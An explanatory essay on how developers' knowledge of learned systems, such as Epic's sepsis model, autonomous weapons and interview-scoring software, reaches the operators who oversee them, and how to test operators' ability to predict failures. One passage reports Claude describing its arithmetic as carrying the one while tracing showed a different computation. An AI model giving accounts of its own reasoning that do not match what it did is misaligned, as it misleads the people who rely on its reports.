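# Passing developers' knowledge of learned systems to the people who operate them

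## What developers and operators each know about a learned system

A learned system's behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include spam filters, chatbots, software that recognises pedestrians for a car, and programs that score hospital patients for risk. The system's developers are the people who design, train or test it and can see its data, test results or internals. Its operators, such as drivers, nurses, soldiers or benefits caseworkers, use or supervise it once it is running and must act on its output, override it or stop it. Developers know things about the system that operators do not. Passing knowledge from makers to users is an old problem with all machines, but learned systems make it harder because there is a good deal about them that even their developers do not know.

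The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its second version, released in 2022, gives every patient a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Epic supplies the trained model, and a hospital group can then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on the records of the group's past patients. As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it.

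The meaning of a sepsis score of 30 depends on the hospital, and a nurse can't tell from the number alone how to interpret it or whether it is reliable. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and calculated the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard any score from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count has come back, because its own tests showed that such scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases fell within that window, so the model produced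 no usable score for them.

### Trained, not specified

Testers of conventional software can often work from a list. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, the vendor of an encryption product claims particular cipher suites, versions and key sizes, and a laboratory checks them one at a time. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, points out that no step of this procedure works for a machine-learned component. The component's behaviour is "a learned function, not a list", its version changes whenever its parameters do, and its typical failures are discovered rather than specified in advance. It is unclear what a requirement for a classifier should state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for physical machines with learned parts, whose safety requirements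 rarely come as complete formal specifications. An engineer can usually trace an unexpected failure in conventional software to a faulty line of code, but a classifier that misses a case has not violated any written rule.

Developers therefore know a learned system indirectly, through the data they trained it on, the tests they thought to run, and whatever they can learn by looking inside. Some systems are much easier to inspect than others. The first Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, so anyone who has the formula can see how much each input counts. The second adds up the results of many small decision trees and is harder to read. Large language models are harder still. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies its models acquire in training as "inscrutable to us". The company's tracing method captured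 only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of some tens of words. The findings also surprised the researchers, who had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes ahead and found that it did.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of a learned system falls into four kinds: its purpose and intended conditions, its measured performance, its known failures, and the internal causes of its outputs. Different people tend to have different kinds.

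The developer decides a system's purpose, and operators usually hear of it in some form, but they are less likely to hear what the system was actually trained to do. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the first Epic model, explained this problem in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, whereas a hospital would rather be warned of the cases that clinicians are about to miss.

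Developers are also the first to have measurements of a system's performance. Epic's information sheet for that first model gave an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also reports that the model missed 67% of sepsis patients while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The two sides had defined sepsis and its starting time differently, and Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

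Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting, even when the definition is settled. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second model had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated by hospital stay and 0.62 when evaluated by individual prediction, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer alerts one by one. The hospital's analysts can measure performance locally, which makes them developers in the sense used here, though with a narrower view than Epic's.

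Developers and operators each know only part of how a learned system fails. Epic knew that scores without a blood count were unreliable, and each hospital knew how fast its laboratory worked. Both pieces of knowledge were needed to learn that the flaw affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Clinicians also know things about the patient that could expose an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient really takes the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record may not show, while the software has the latest test results and trends. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reviews literature in which staff likewise counted the cues they could see at the bedside among their advantages over automated alerts.

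Operators often ask what inside a system caused its output, which is the kind of knowledge developers can least reliably supply. A nurse quoted in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* wanted to know the "reason behind alert" and the patient's earlier trend. A partial answer exists for the first Epic model, which used antibiotics as an input. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance. When an alert follows an antibiotic order, the clinician may already have suspected what it reports. Asking a language model how it reached an answer is no substitute for inspecting it. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one. The trace showed two parallel computations, one approximating the sum and the other determining the last digit.

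### Three gaps

An operator may lack any of this knowledge for one of three reasons, each with a different remedy: the developers know it but do not share it, they share it but the operator does not absorb or use it, or nobody knows it.

When developers withhold what they know, the remedy is disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for policymakers, says that makers of general-purpose AI often withhold information about training data, safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or the security of the model. An undisclosed figure may also be sound. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, close to the 0.82 to 0.92 that the four health systems measured. But Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source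 of Epic's figures, and ward nurses don't have access to such meetings.

Knowledge can also be lost between the developer and the buyer. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on language models in emergency settings, observes that the people selling a product may not understand how it works, and that engineers who build on another company's model may know its programming interface but little about the underlying technology. What the original developer discloses helps the operator only if everyone in between passes it on.

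People can learn how a system works and still not use that knowledge. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. People who saw the longer video did better on questions about the mechanism, but they requested, accepted and edited suggestions much as the others did, and their finished letters contained more errors per word. The experiment was small, and fewer people in the longer-video group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), though the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference in accepting faulty suggestions. More fundamentally, the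 extra lesson covered how suggestions arise, not where the mistakes would be, so it was of little use for catching errors.

The remedy here is to choose what to teach, to rehearse, and to provide onboarding, which is instruction about a particular system before a person starts using it. But teaching has limits. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a military commander may know a great deal about warfare and very little about software, and that nobody should expect such users to know an opaque system as well as its developers do. It proposes restricting a system's deployment to suit the limits of its users' knowledge.

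The computer scientist Ed Felten made a related distinction between algorithms that are confidential and algorithms that experts understand but that are too complex for a layperson to follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes his scheme. Publishing a confidential algorithm does not make it less complex. Neither category covers a system that its own developers cannot explain. Their choices are to test it more, restrict its use, or tell operators plainly that they cannot explain it.

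### New to the operator, new to the system

Every kind of ignorance does the most harm in a novel condition, which is a situation absent or rare in the system's training and testing, in the operator's training, or in both. It matters which of these applies. A nurse who moves from Michigan to Emory sees scores that mean something different from those she is used to. The situation is new to her but not to the model, which Emory fine-tuned on its own past patients, and a colleague can quickly explain what the scores mean there.

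A situation can also be familiar to the operators but new to the system. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first model in two county emergency departments and found that a random alert would have matched it on specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly raised no alert. The staff saw such patients every day. One suspected cause of the model's weak results in several hospitals is that it had learned from a different population. If that is why it failed here, the patients were unfamiliar only to the model, and the nurses' experience could not have changed that.

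COVID-19 was new to both developers and operators. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, while daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%. The model may have been misreading an unfamiliar disease, or it may have been correctly reading a population that had become much sicker once hospitals cancelled routine surgery. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is right, and in April 2020 neither Epic nor the nurses could have looked up the answer.

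An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limit of what the system can handle, whether or not anyone has met it before. A patient who has no blood count in the first hour is an edge case for the current Epic model, even though such patients are ordinary in an emergency department.

### Mental models and the error boundary

People who work with a system form a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about how it behaves that they use to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. A functional model can be enough for some predictions. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers what she types once she presses "save". She knows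 nothing about disks or memory, but she correctly expects to lose her work if she switches the machine off before saving.

For an operator who must accept or reject a system's output, the most useful part of a mental model is a sense of when that output will be wrong. Bansal and colleagues call the line between correct and incorrect outputs the error boundary, and define it as a function that returns true if the system's output *h*(*x*) for an input *x* is correct and false if it is not. The operator has an approximate version of this function, based on whatever features of the case she can see. Where her version differs from the actual boundary, she will either accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,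 leads operators to accept wrong outputs.

Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is a simple rule, but it becomes less exact if the system errs on only nine in ten such patients. The errors may seem partly random to the operator because two patients who look identical to her can differ on a feature that only the software uses. A developer who can see that feature may be able to find a rule that explains the errors. The definition of the boundary also assumes agreement about what "correct" means, which Epic and Michigan did not have for the first sepsis model. The same alert could be correct by the billing codes and wrong by the clinical criteria.

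### Predicting, controlling and explaining

A good mental model should give an operator the separate abilities to predict, control and explain a system. Predicting means saying beforehand what the system will do with an input, including whether it will make a mistake. Simulatability is how well a person can do this on new inputs, given what they have been told or shown. Controlling means getting an acceptable result by steering the system, overriding it or switching it off. Explaining means giving the actual cause of the output.

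Bansal and colleagues observed people predicting an AI's errors in a game without being able to explain them. Players watched objects pass on an assembly line and decided whether to accept the verdict of an AI called Marvin on whether each was defective. Accepting a correct verdict earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost sixteen. One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour was irrelevant. From then on she knew when to overrule Marvin, but she didn't know why it failed on small circles, and the game contained no explanation for her to find.

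Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. It had control without explanation, since it could stop the alerts without knowing whether the model or the patients had changed. Conversely, Singh's account of the billing codes explains why the first model did worse than advertised, but a nurse cannot use it to predict which of tonight's patients the model will miss. A nurse who knows that a score will be unreliable until the blood count arrives can predict the problem but cannot make the laboratory work faster.

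People who understand a system better do sometimes use it better. Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people a music recommender to use for five days. Everyone first had a tutorial, which for half of them covered the recommender's inner workings. Those whose understanding improved most over the five days were also the most likely to get the recommender to play what they wanted. The researchers assigned the tutorials at random, but not how much each person's understanding improved, so keener users may have done better at both. In the writing-assistant experiment, by contrast, people understood more and let more errors through. Together, the two results help explain why researchers still disagree about how much of a system's workings an operator needs to know.

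## How much an operator needs to understand

Much of the argument about how well operators must understand a system concerns weapons, because soldiers use them in places no designer foresaw and are responsible for the results. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* makes knowledge of the weapon the first basis of control and lists several ways to fall short of it: poor training, an incomplete understanding of the system, ignorance of how it makes decisions, and a poor sense of its capabilities. A gunner may have only one of these faults. For example, he may know exactly which targets a missile can hit without knowing how its guidance works, and researchers disagree about whether he is missing anything important.

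### Knowing what and knowing why

For autonomous weapons, Roff and Danks answer in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* that he is. They mean near-future machines that select and engage targets without a human operator, respond to changes in their surroundings, and plan beyond the immediate goal. These machines need not be learned systems, though Roff and Danks expect learning to make the problem worse.

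Their argument, which they also set out in a 2018 paper, rests on two senses of trust. "Thin" trust comes from knowing what something will do. A record of reliable behaviour is enough to support it, but only in similar contexts. "Thick" trust comes from knowing why something will act, and it can extend to new contexts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because battlefield conditions change quickly and training can't include them all. An autonomous weapon can behave in new ways even in a familiar context, so soldiers struggle to know what it will do. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so their usual way of working out why someone acts may not apply. Roff and Danks conclude that trust in such a weapon is largely unattainable under current training, doctrine and practice, and that, paradoxically, more autonomy means less trust.

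The argument depends heavily on the premise that prediction works only in known contexts, which is too strong. The player in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game gives the premise some support, since learning about small red circles did not prepare her for small blue ones. But if a developer had told her that the AI fails on small circles, without saying why, she would have been ready for any colour. A well-chosen statement of what a system does can therefore hold in cases nobody has rehearsed, provided they differ only in ways that don't matter. However, people often work out which differences matter from knowing why the system fails.

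The "why" that Danks wants soldiers to have is also much less than an account of a system's computations. In an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, he says that trusting a system in a novel circumstance takes an understanding of what it prioritises, how it values the world and what actions it has available. This kind of understanding suits a planning system with written goals better than a classifier, and it leaves out errors of perception. Danks mentions that pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the vision software in many autonomous vehicles read it as a speed limit sign. A passenger who knew only that the car prioritises obeying signs would confidently expect it to stop, so she would also need to know what the car is likely to misread.

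The complaint about military training is now slightly out of date, at least in Britain. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, part of a discussion tool made with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, connects Roff and Danks's concerns to JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. The directive requires people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and to understand their systems' behaviour and limits. A companion card, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, asks operators for "practical understanding of system behaviours, fail states, and operational limits" and leaves model architecture and the history of the data to developers. This is mostly knowledge of what the system does, so the ministry has asked for better thin trust more than for thick trust. The written requirement does not show that soldiers have acquired either.

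Direct evidence about trust in learned systems is also scarce. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that most research concerns conventional automation, such as autopilots and industrial robots that follow scripts. It adds that people tend to overtrust highly complex systems. This suggests that soldiers may feel more trust in an autonomous weapon just as their grounds for it get weaker. It doesn't refute Roff and Danks, who ask when trust is justified rather than when people feel it.

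### Engineers, users and the people affected

Zhou and Danks (2020) argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that making a system intelligible is valuable only if it helps a person achieve a goal, so people with different goals need different knowledge.

To change the system, engineers need causal-process knowledge of its architecture, parameters, training data and internal states, and of how these produce its behaviour. To get a job done with it, users need function-based knowledge of what the system is meant to do, what its output means, and when it works acceptably. People affected by the system can at most change its inputs, so they need to know which inputs make a difference. With face recognition, for example, an engineer would need to know about the learning algorithm, and the person using the software would need to know what an identification means and when to doubt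 it. The person identified would need to know whether a change in his appearance, the surroundings or the state of the camera would have altered the result.

An operator can know exactly how a system's inputs affect its output without knowing how the system computes it. Suppose a program returns *x*² − *y*² for any two numbers. Someone who knows this can work out the effect of changing either number. The program might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*, but the method makes no difference to someone who only supplies the numbers.

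An operator is a user in this scheme and rarely needs to understand the system's inner workings. Zhou and Danks also think that the knowledge she does need is easy to supply. Developers should already have described the system's intended functions and contexts of use in their design documents, which may need only some translation into the users' language. Companies can share this information without giving away trade secrets, because the sensitive details mostly concern the inner workings. Zhou and Danks add that the developers must have documented their thinking and tested the system properly.

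Those conditions are not enough for a learned system, because its real function can differ from its intended one. A design document for the first Epic sepsis model could have sincerely stated that the model predicts sepsis. More testing against the billing codes it had learned from would not have revealed that it was actually predicting clinicians' recognition of sepsis. No one would have guessed from the stated purpose that antibiotics were among its inputs. Zhou and Danks expect a description of a system's function to largely imply which inputs matter. With a learned system, a developer may instead have to alter inputs one at a time to discover the function.

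The claim that users' knowledge takes little work to produce is therefore true only of what a learned system is for. Someone has to measure what the system actually does and where its limits are, often at each place of use. Wong and colleagues needed more than 200,000 patient encounters to find out what Epic's second model could do at four health systems. The division between engineers, users and affected people still holds despite this objection, but a user's share of the knowledge can take nearly as much work to produce as an engineer's.

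Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. A simplification does a user no harm if its wrong implications concern only conditions she never meets. This rule is sensible for routine work but risky in novel conditions, where those implications may affect her for the first time. Whoever simplifies the instructions therefore needs to record the conditions in which the simplification no longer holds.

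### Handlers and their dogs

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) doubts that explanations are much help to the people who use a system in the field. He begins with weapons such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and generally contain no AI. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain it. Wood then asks what explanation would add for a system that is opaque, meaning that people can't follow how it gets from input to output.

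If the system operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. One given beforehand would have to cover every object, angle and light condition that might matter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a human can intervene, explanations might help, but combat leaves little time to read them, and a bad one misleads. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier was given a picture of a dog and produced heatmaps of the points that counted as evidence for each answer. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Soldiers might need to train as computer scientists to understand an explanation detailed enough to reveal such faults.

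He also worries that explanations could weaken the case for the long joint training he considers essential. Commanders may come to think that anyone trained on one AI system can operate another because the new system will come with explanations, or they may treat explainability as a formality before deployment. He thinks explanations belong mainly with the designers who build a system and the troubleshooters who repair it.

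Operators should instead resemble the handlers of combat dogs, a remedy that Roff and Danks had also listed. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but long experience with the dog usually makes the handler better at predicting its behavior than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including a faster and more frantic one that means Buddy has found food. He doubts that this description would help a stranger, who would have no other sniffing to compare it with.

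If that is right, it limits what developers can put in writing for anyone. But Buddy's case also shows a use for written knowledge. Wood puts him on the lead when he finds food because some common human foods can kill dogs, which an owner should not learn by experience. People can learn through practice what happens often and has quick results, but someone who already knows about rare, serious failures has to warn them.

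Practice helps even less in conditions that nobody has practised in. Wood accepts that AI systems will almost always be able to surprise people, because no training covers every scenario from every angle in every kind of weather. He says the handler must then recognise that the dog may be unpredictable and respond accordingly. At best, experience helps her recognise that she can no longer predict what it will do.

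Even that depends on her noticing that the condition is new, and nurses have no reason to notice when the patients they see every day differ from those in the model's training data. A dog's behaviour may show that something is wrong, but a sepsis score of 30 looks the same whether or not the blood count has come back. Months of good results in ordinary conditions could give an operator the same false confidence that Wood expects explanations to produce. Developers can help by telling operators which populations, places and tasks the training data covered, so that operators can spot familiar cases that the data didn't include.

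The evidence for Wood's position is mostly analogy. His main historical case is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between the crew, their equipment and other units, and argues that an explainable system would not have prevented it. But the ship's Aegis combat system was conventional automation, which its designers could in principle have explained. The case's lessons about overconfidence and bad interfaces apply to learned systems, but it isn't evidence of whether explanations help when even a system's developers find its behaviour hard to explain.

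Others in the military debate want more explanation, including Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The law of war requires attacks to discriminate between military targets and civilians, so a commander might need an explanation to justify an attack even if the explanation did not improve her predictions.

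### Predictable to whom, and where

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines predictability and understandability. A later summary of the institute's work, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), reports that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the system, the person's capacity to understand it, and the environment. A developer who certifies a weapon as predictable would therefore have to specify for which operators and in which surroundings.

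Holland Michel gives the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. The drone may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, yet the people who launch it can't know what actions it will take, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a human scout, and that operators should ask what the drone will do given a particular input. This is a useful correction, because operators can't foresee the whole mission but can learn conditional predictions, such as what the drone will do if a tunnel forks. Those predictions still apply when familiar obstacles appear in an unfamiliar order, but operators will have none for a kind of obstacle the drone has never met.

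Holland Michel pursued such cases in a follow-up report on what he calls known unknowns. He told UNIDIR that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". An operator can know that failures will happen without knowing which ones or when. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be unfair to blame someone for a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all such systems fail might itself be a reason to anticipate harm. They also warn that requiring people to understand and foresee a complex system's actions may burden them more than conventional weapons do. A practical response is to give operators some actions that are safe to take before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

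According to the same summary, investigators need to know after an attack why the system behaved as it did and why the effects followed. They must also judge whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm and followed the rules. An operator can answer for what she expected and what precautions she took, but the explanation of the system's behaviour has to come from its logs and its developers.

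### Oversight judged by the harm it prevents

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It calls oversight effective to the extent that harms become less likely and less severe, a standard that does not start from understanding. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and responds partly to the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems.

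Being effective in this sense demands more of some operators than of others. The least demanding form is handover, in which the operator takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection demands more, because the operator must spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Appropriate reliance demands the most, and ideally the operator and system together do better than either would alone. A safety driver who only has to take the wheel needs a different education from a radiologist who must tell the software's good findings from its bad ones.

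The framework also separates understanding from the other things an operator needs. To monitor a system, she must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that will work in time. A nurse who understands a sepsis alert very well is still a poor safeguard if the hospital gives her no time to check the patient. Gaube and colleagues add that explanations and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

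One framework divides the work among several people. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in performance, and compliance staff check that the hospital meets its obligations. This reduces how much any one operator must know, and lets others in the organisation hold the causal-process knowledge that the radiologist doesn't need. People who review results over days or weeks may discover a new kind of failure that no individual could see, but too late to help the radiologist who reads the first affected scan. Applying the framework on paper to four kinds of work exposed some unclear responsibilities, but whether it prevented harm was not measured.

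### A target for one operator

One of those four examples, a system that scores recorded job interviews, is specific enough to show what a target might look like. Applicants film themselves answering questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, which learned from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. The operator is a hiring manager who decides whom to interview in person, and she can ignore the score. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially if English is not the applicant's first language, and the errors can lower the rating. A warning tool tracks sound quality and transcription errors for her.

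The manager first needs to know what the score means. Gaube and colleagues do not say whether the software learned to imitate past hiring decisions or to predict performance in the job, and a design document that gave its purpose as measuring "applicant fit" could describe either. Her developers should tell her which it is, because software that imitates past decisions is likely to repeat past managers' mistakes. Before she looks at a score, she should then be able to say how far she expects to trust it.

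| Situation | What she should predict | What she should be ready to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sound; English is the applicant's first language | Errors in the transcript, and a score that may be too low | Watch the video and judge it without the score |
| Poor sound; English is not the first language | More errors, and a greater risk of a score that is too low | Judge without the score and report the case to the technicians |
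| Good sound; a strong accent or dialect | Possible errors despite the clear recording | Compare the transcript with the video before using the score |
| Good sound and an accurate transcript; a kind of job that none of the 1,000 earlier applicants sought | Nothing, because she has no basis for a prediction | Judge without the score and tell the technicians why |

She could rehearse the first three situations, because they follow from weaknesses that the developers know about. The last is a novel condition, and the warning tool will not flag it because it checks the recording and the transcript but not the rating. She can recognise it only if the developers have told her which jobs the earlier applicants wanted.

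She also needs the means to act. Gaube and colleagues point out that bad scores may get through when there are many applicants and little time. If she has to set aside one score in five, her employer must give her time to watch those videos. The technicians or compliance officers are responsible for stopping the software altogether, so she must know whom to call and be free to work without scores until they respond.

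Suppose an applicant she turned down asks why. She should be able to say whether she used the score, what she knew at the time about its reliability, and what she did about any doubts. If the score counted against him, he is entitled to know whether a clearer recording or a different answer would have changed it, which is the kind of information Zhou and Danks say affected people need. She can't work that out from the score, but the technicians might be able to by rerunning the software on an altered recording or transcript. If they can't either, she should tell him so rather than offer a plausible guess.

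## Testing whether an operator can predict, control and explain the system

An employer can turn the hiring manager's targets into a test by giving her recordings she has never seen, asking what scores she expects, and watching what she does about them. The employer should write this test before anyone writes her training, but developers usually work in the reverse order. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, observe that evaluation often comes too late to guide a design. They describe makers of explainable AI who start from an assumption about what makes a good explanation and build software around it, without ever showing that the software helps anyone.

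### Setting failures aside

Writing the test early lets its author keep some known failures out of the training. Suppose the developers know of ten ways the interview software goes wrong. If the training covers all ten, the employer can't find out how the manager copes with a kind of failure she was never taught. The author can instead pick three at random and save them for the test, where they stand in for failures that nobody has discovered. They do this imperfectly, because undiscovered failures may be harder to notice. The employer must also teach her the three after the test, before she starts work, and once everyone in the office knows them, the author will need new ones.

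The manager should take one version of the test before the course and another after it. Otherwise, a good result may only reflect what she already knew. A comparison group that takes both versions without taking the course shows how much people improve just by practising the test.

The test's author should also fix the pass mark in advance. Exam boards often ask judges to estimate, for each question, the chance that a barely competent candidate would succeed, and then add up the estimates. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which also promotes their own test of working with AI. They would let a serious mistake cap the result, so that good answers elsewhere can't make up for it. They note that in one medical school's data, many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to a patient's safety.

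### Why not just ask them?

Testing people at work is expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast it with checklists, which are simple but may not be effective. Questionnaires and quizzes are cheaper than testing people at work, but they don't measure how people perform there.

How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation in general and found that people who trusted it more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. The finding should carry over to learned systems, because the difference between trust and dependence probably doesn't come from how engineers built the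 machine. Even an accurate measure of dependence would not be enough, since someone who depends on every output also depends on the wrong ones.

Satisfaction has a similar weakness. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and warn that extra explanation may increase trust without increasing understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers. The model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

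A quiz on the manual measures knowledge, but as Peh and colleagues point out, a person who knows that language models make things up may still miss a fabrication in her own work when she is short of time. The writing-assistant experiment found a similar gap between knowledge and performance. If the manager fails the practical test, a quiz afterwards can show whether she never learned a fact or learned it and didn't use it.

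### Predicting

In the prediction test, the manager watches recordings that the software has already scored, without seeing the scores. For each one she writes down the score she expects, whether it will be too low or too high, and how sure she is. She gets no feedback until she has finished, because feedback would turn the test into another lesson. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of prediction forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, she would see a recording and its score, then predict the score for an altered version, such as the same answers recorded on a better microphone.

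The choice of test cases strongly affects the result. Before seeing any explanations, Hong and Roth's participants correctly predicted 82% of the model's answers when the altered question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it overturned an assumption in the original question. A test with only one type of case could make the same operators look competent or incompetent, so it should include several types and report the results for each separately.

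The author should also look for ways to pass without the skill, which Peh and colleagues call "cheap strategies". The manager might judge each applicant herself and assume that the software agrees. If she and the software are both usually right, her predictions will be good even if she knows nothing about the software. She might also guess. If people without the skill pass a question with probability *c*, the question keeps only (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) of the information it would otherwise give about a candidate whose ability matches its difficulty. For a right-or-wrong question, *c* is one half and the fraction is a third, so the test needs three times as many questions. Asking for the expected score as well makes guessing harder.

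### Scoring the predictions

If a system is right 85% of the time, an operator who always answers "right" is 85% accurate but catches no failures. A useful test therefore contains a much higher share of failures than ordinary work does, and its author scores the answers on failures and on correct outputs separately.

Imagine a test with 20 failures of kinds that the course taught, 20 of kinds that it left out, and 20 correct outputs. The operator flags 16 of the taught failures and 6 of the untaught ones, and wrongly flags 4 of the correct outputs. Her hit rate *H* is the share of failures she flags, and her false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs she flags. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

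*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a proportion *p* of the area to its left. A *d′* of zero means she flags failures and correct outputs at the same rate.

| | Taught kinds | Untaught kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 16/20 = 80% | 6/20 = 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 4/20 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Calculation | 0.84 − (−0.84) | −0.52 − (−0.84) |
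| *d′* | about 1.7 | about 0.3 |

Her knowledge barely transferred. If the two kinds of failure had been equally easy for her, a gap as wide as 16 against 6 would occur by luck only about four times in a thousand. Her 6 hits against 4 false alarms could easily be luck, because someone who flagged ten of those 40 cases at random would catch six or more failures over a third of the time. She may have learned something general about how the system fails, but this test is little evidence that she did.

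Overall accuracy would have hidden even what she did learn. Out of 1,000 ordinary outputs, 150 will be wrong. If they are all of taught kinds and she performs as she did in the test, she will catch 120 of them and needlessly flag 170 correct outputs. That makes her 80% accurate, while a colleague who approves everything would be 85% accurate. Her checking is still worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a needless flag. If the failures are all of untaught kinds, she will catch only 45, and a missed failure would have to do nearly four times as much harm for her checking to be worthwhile.

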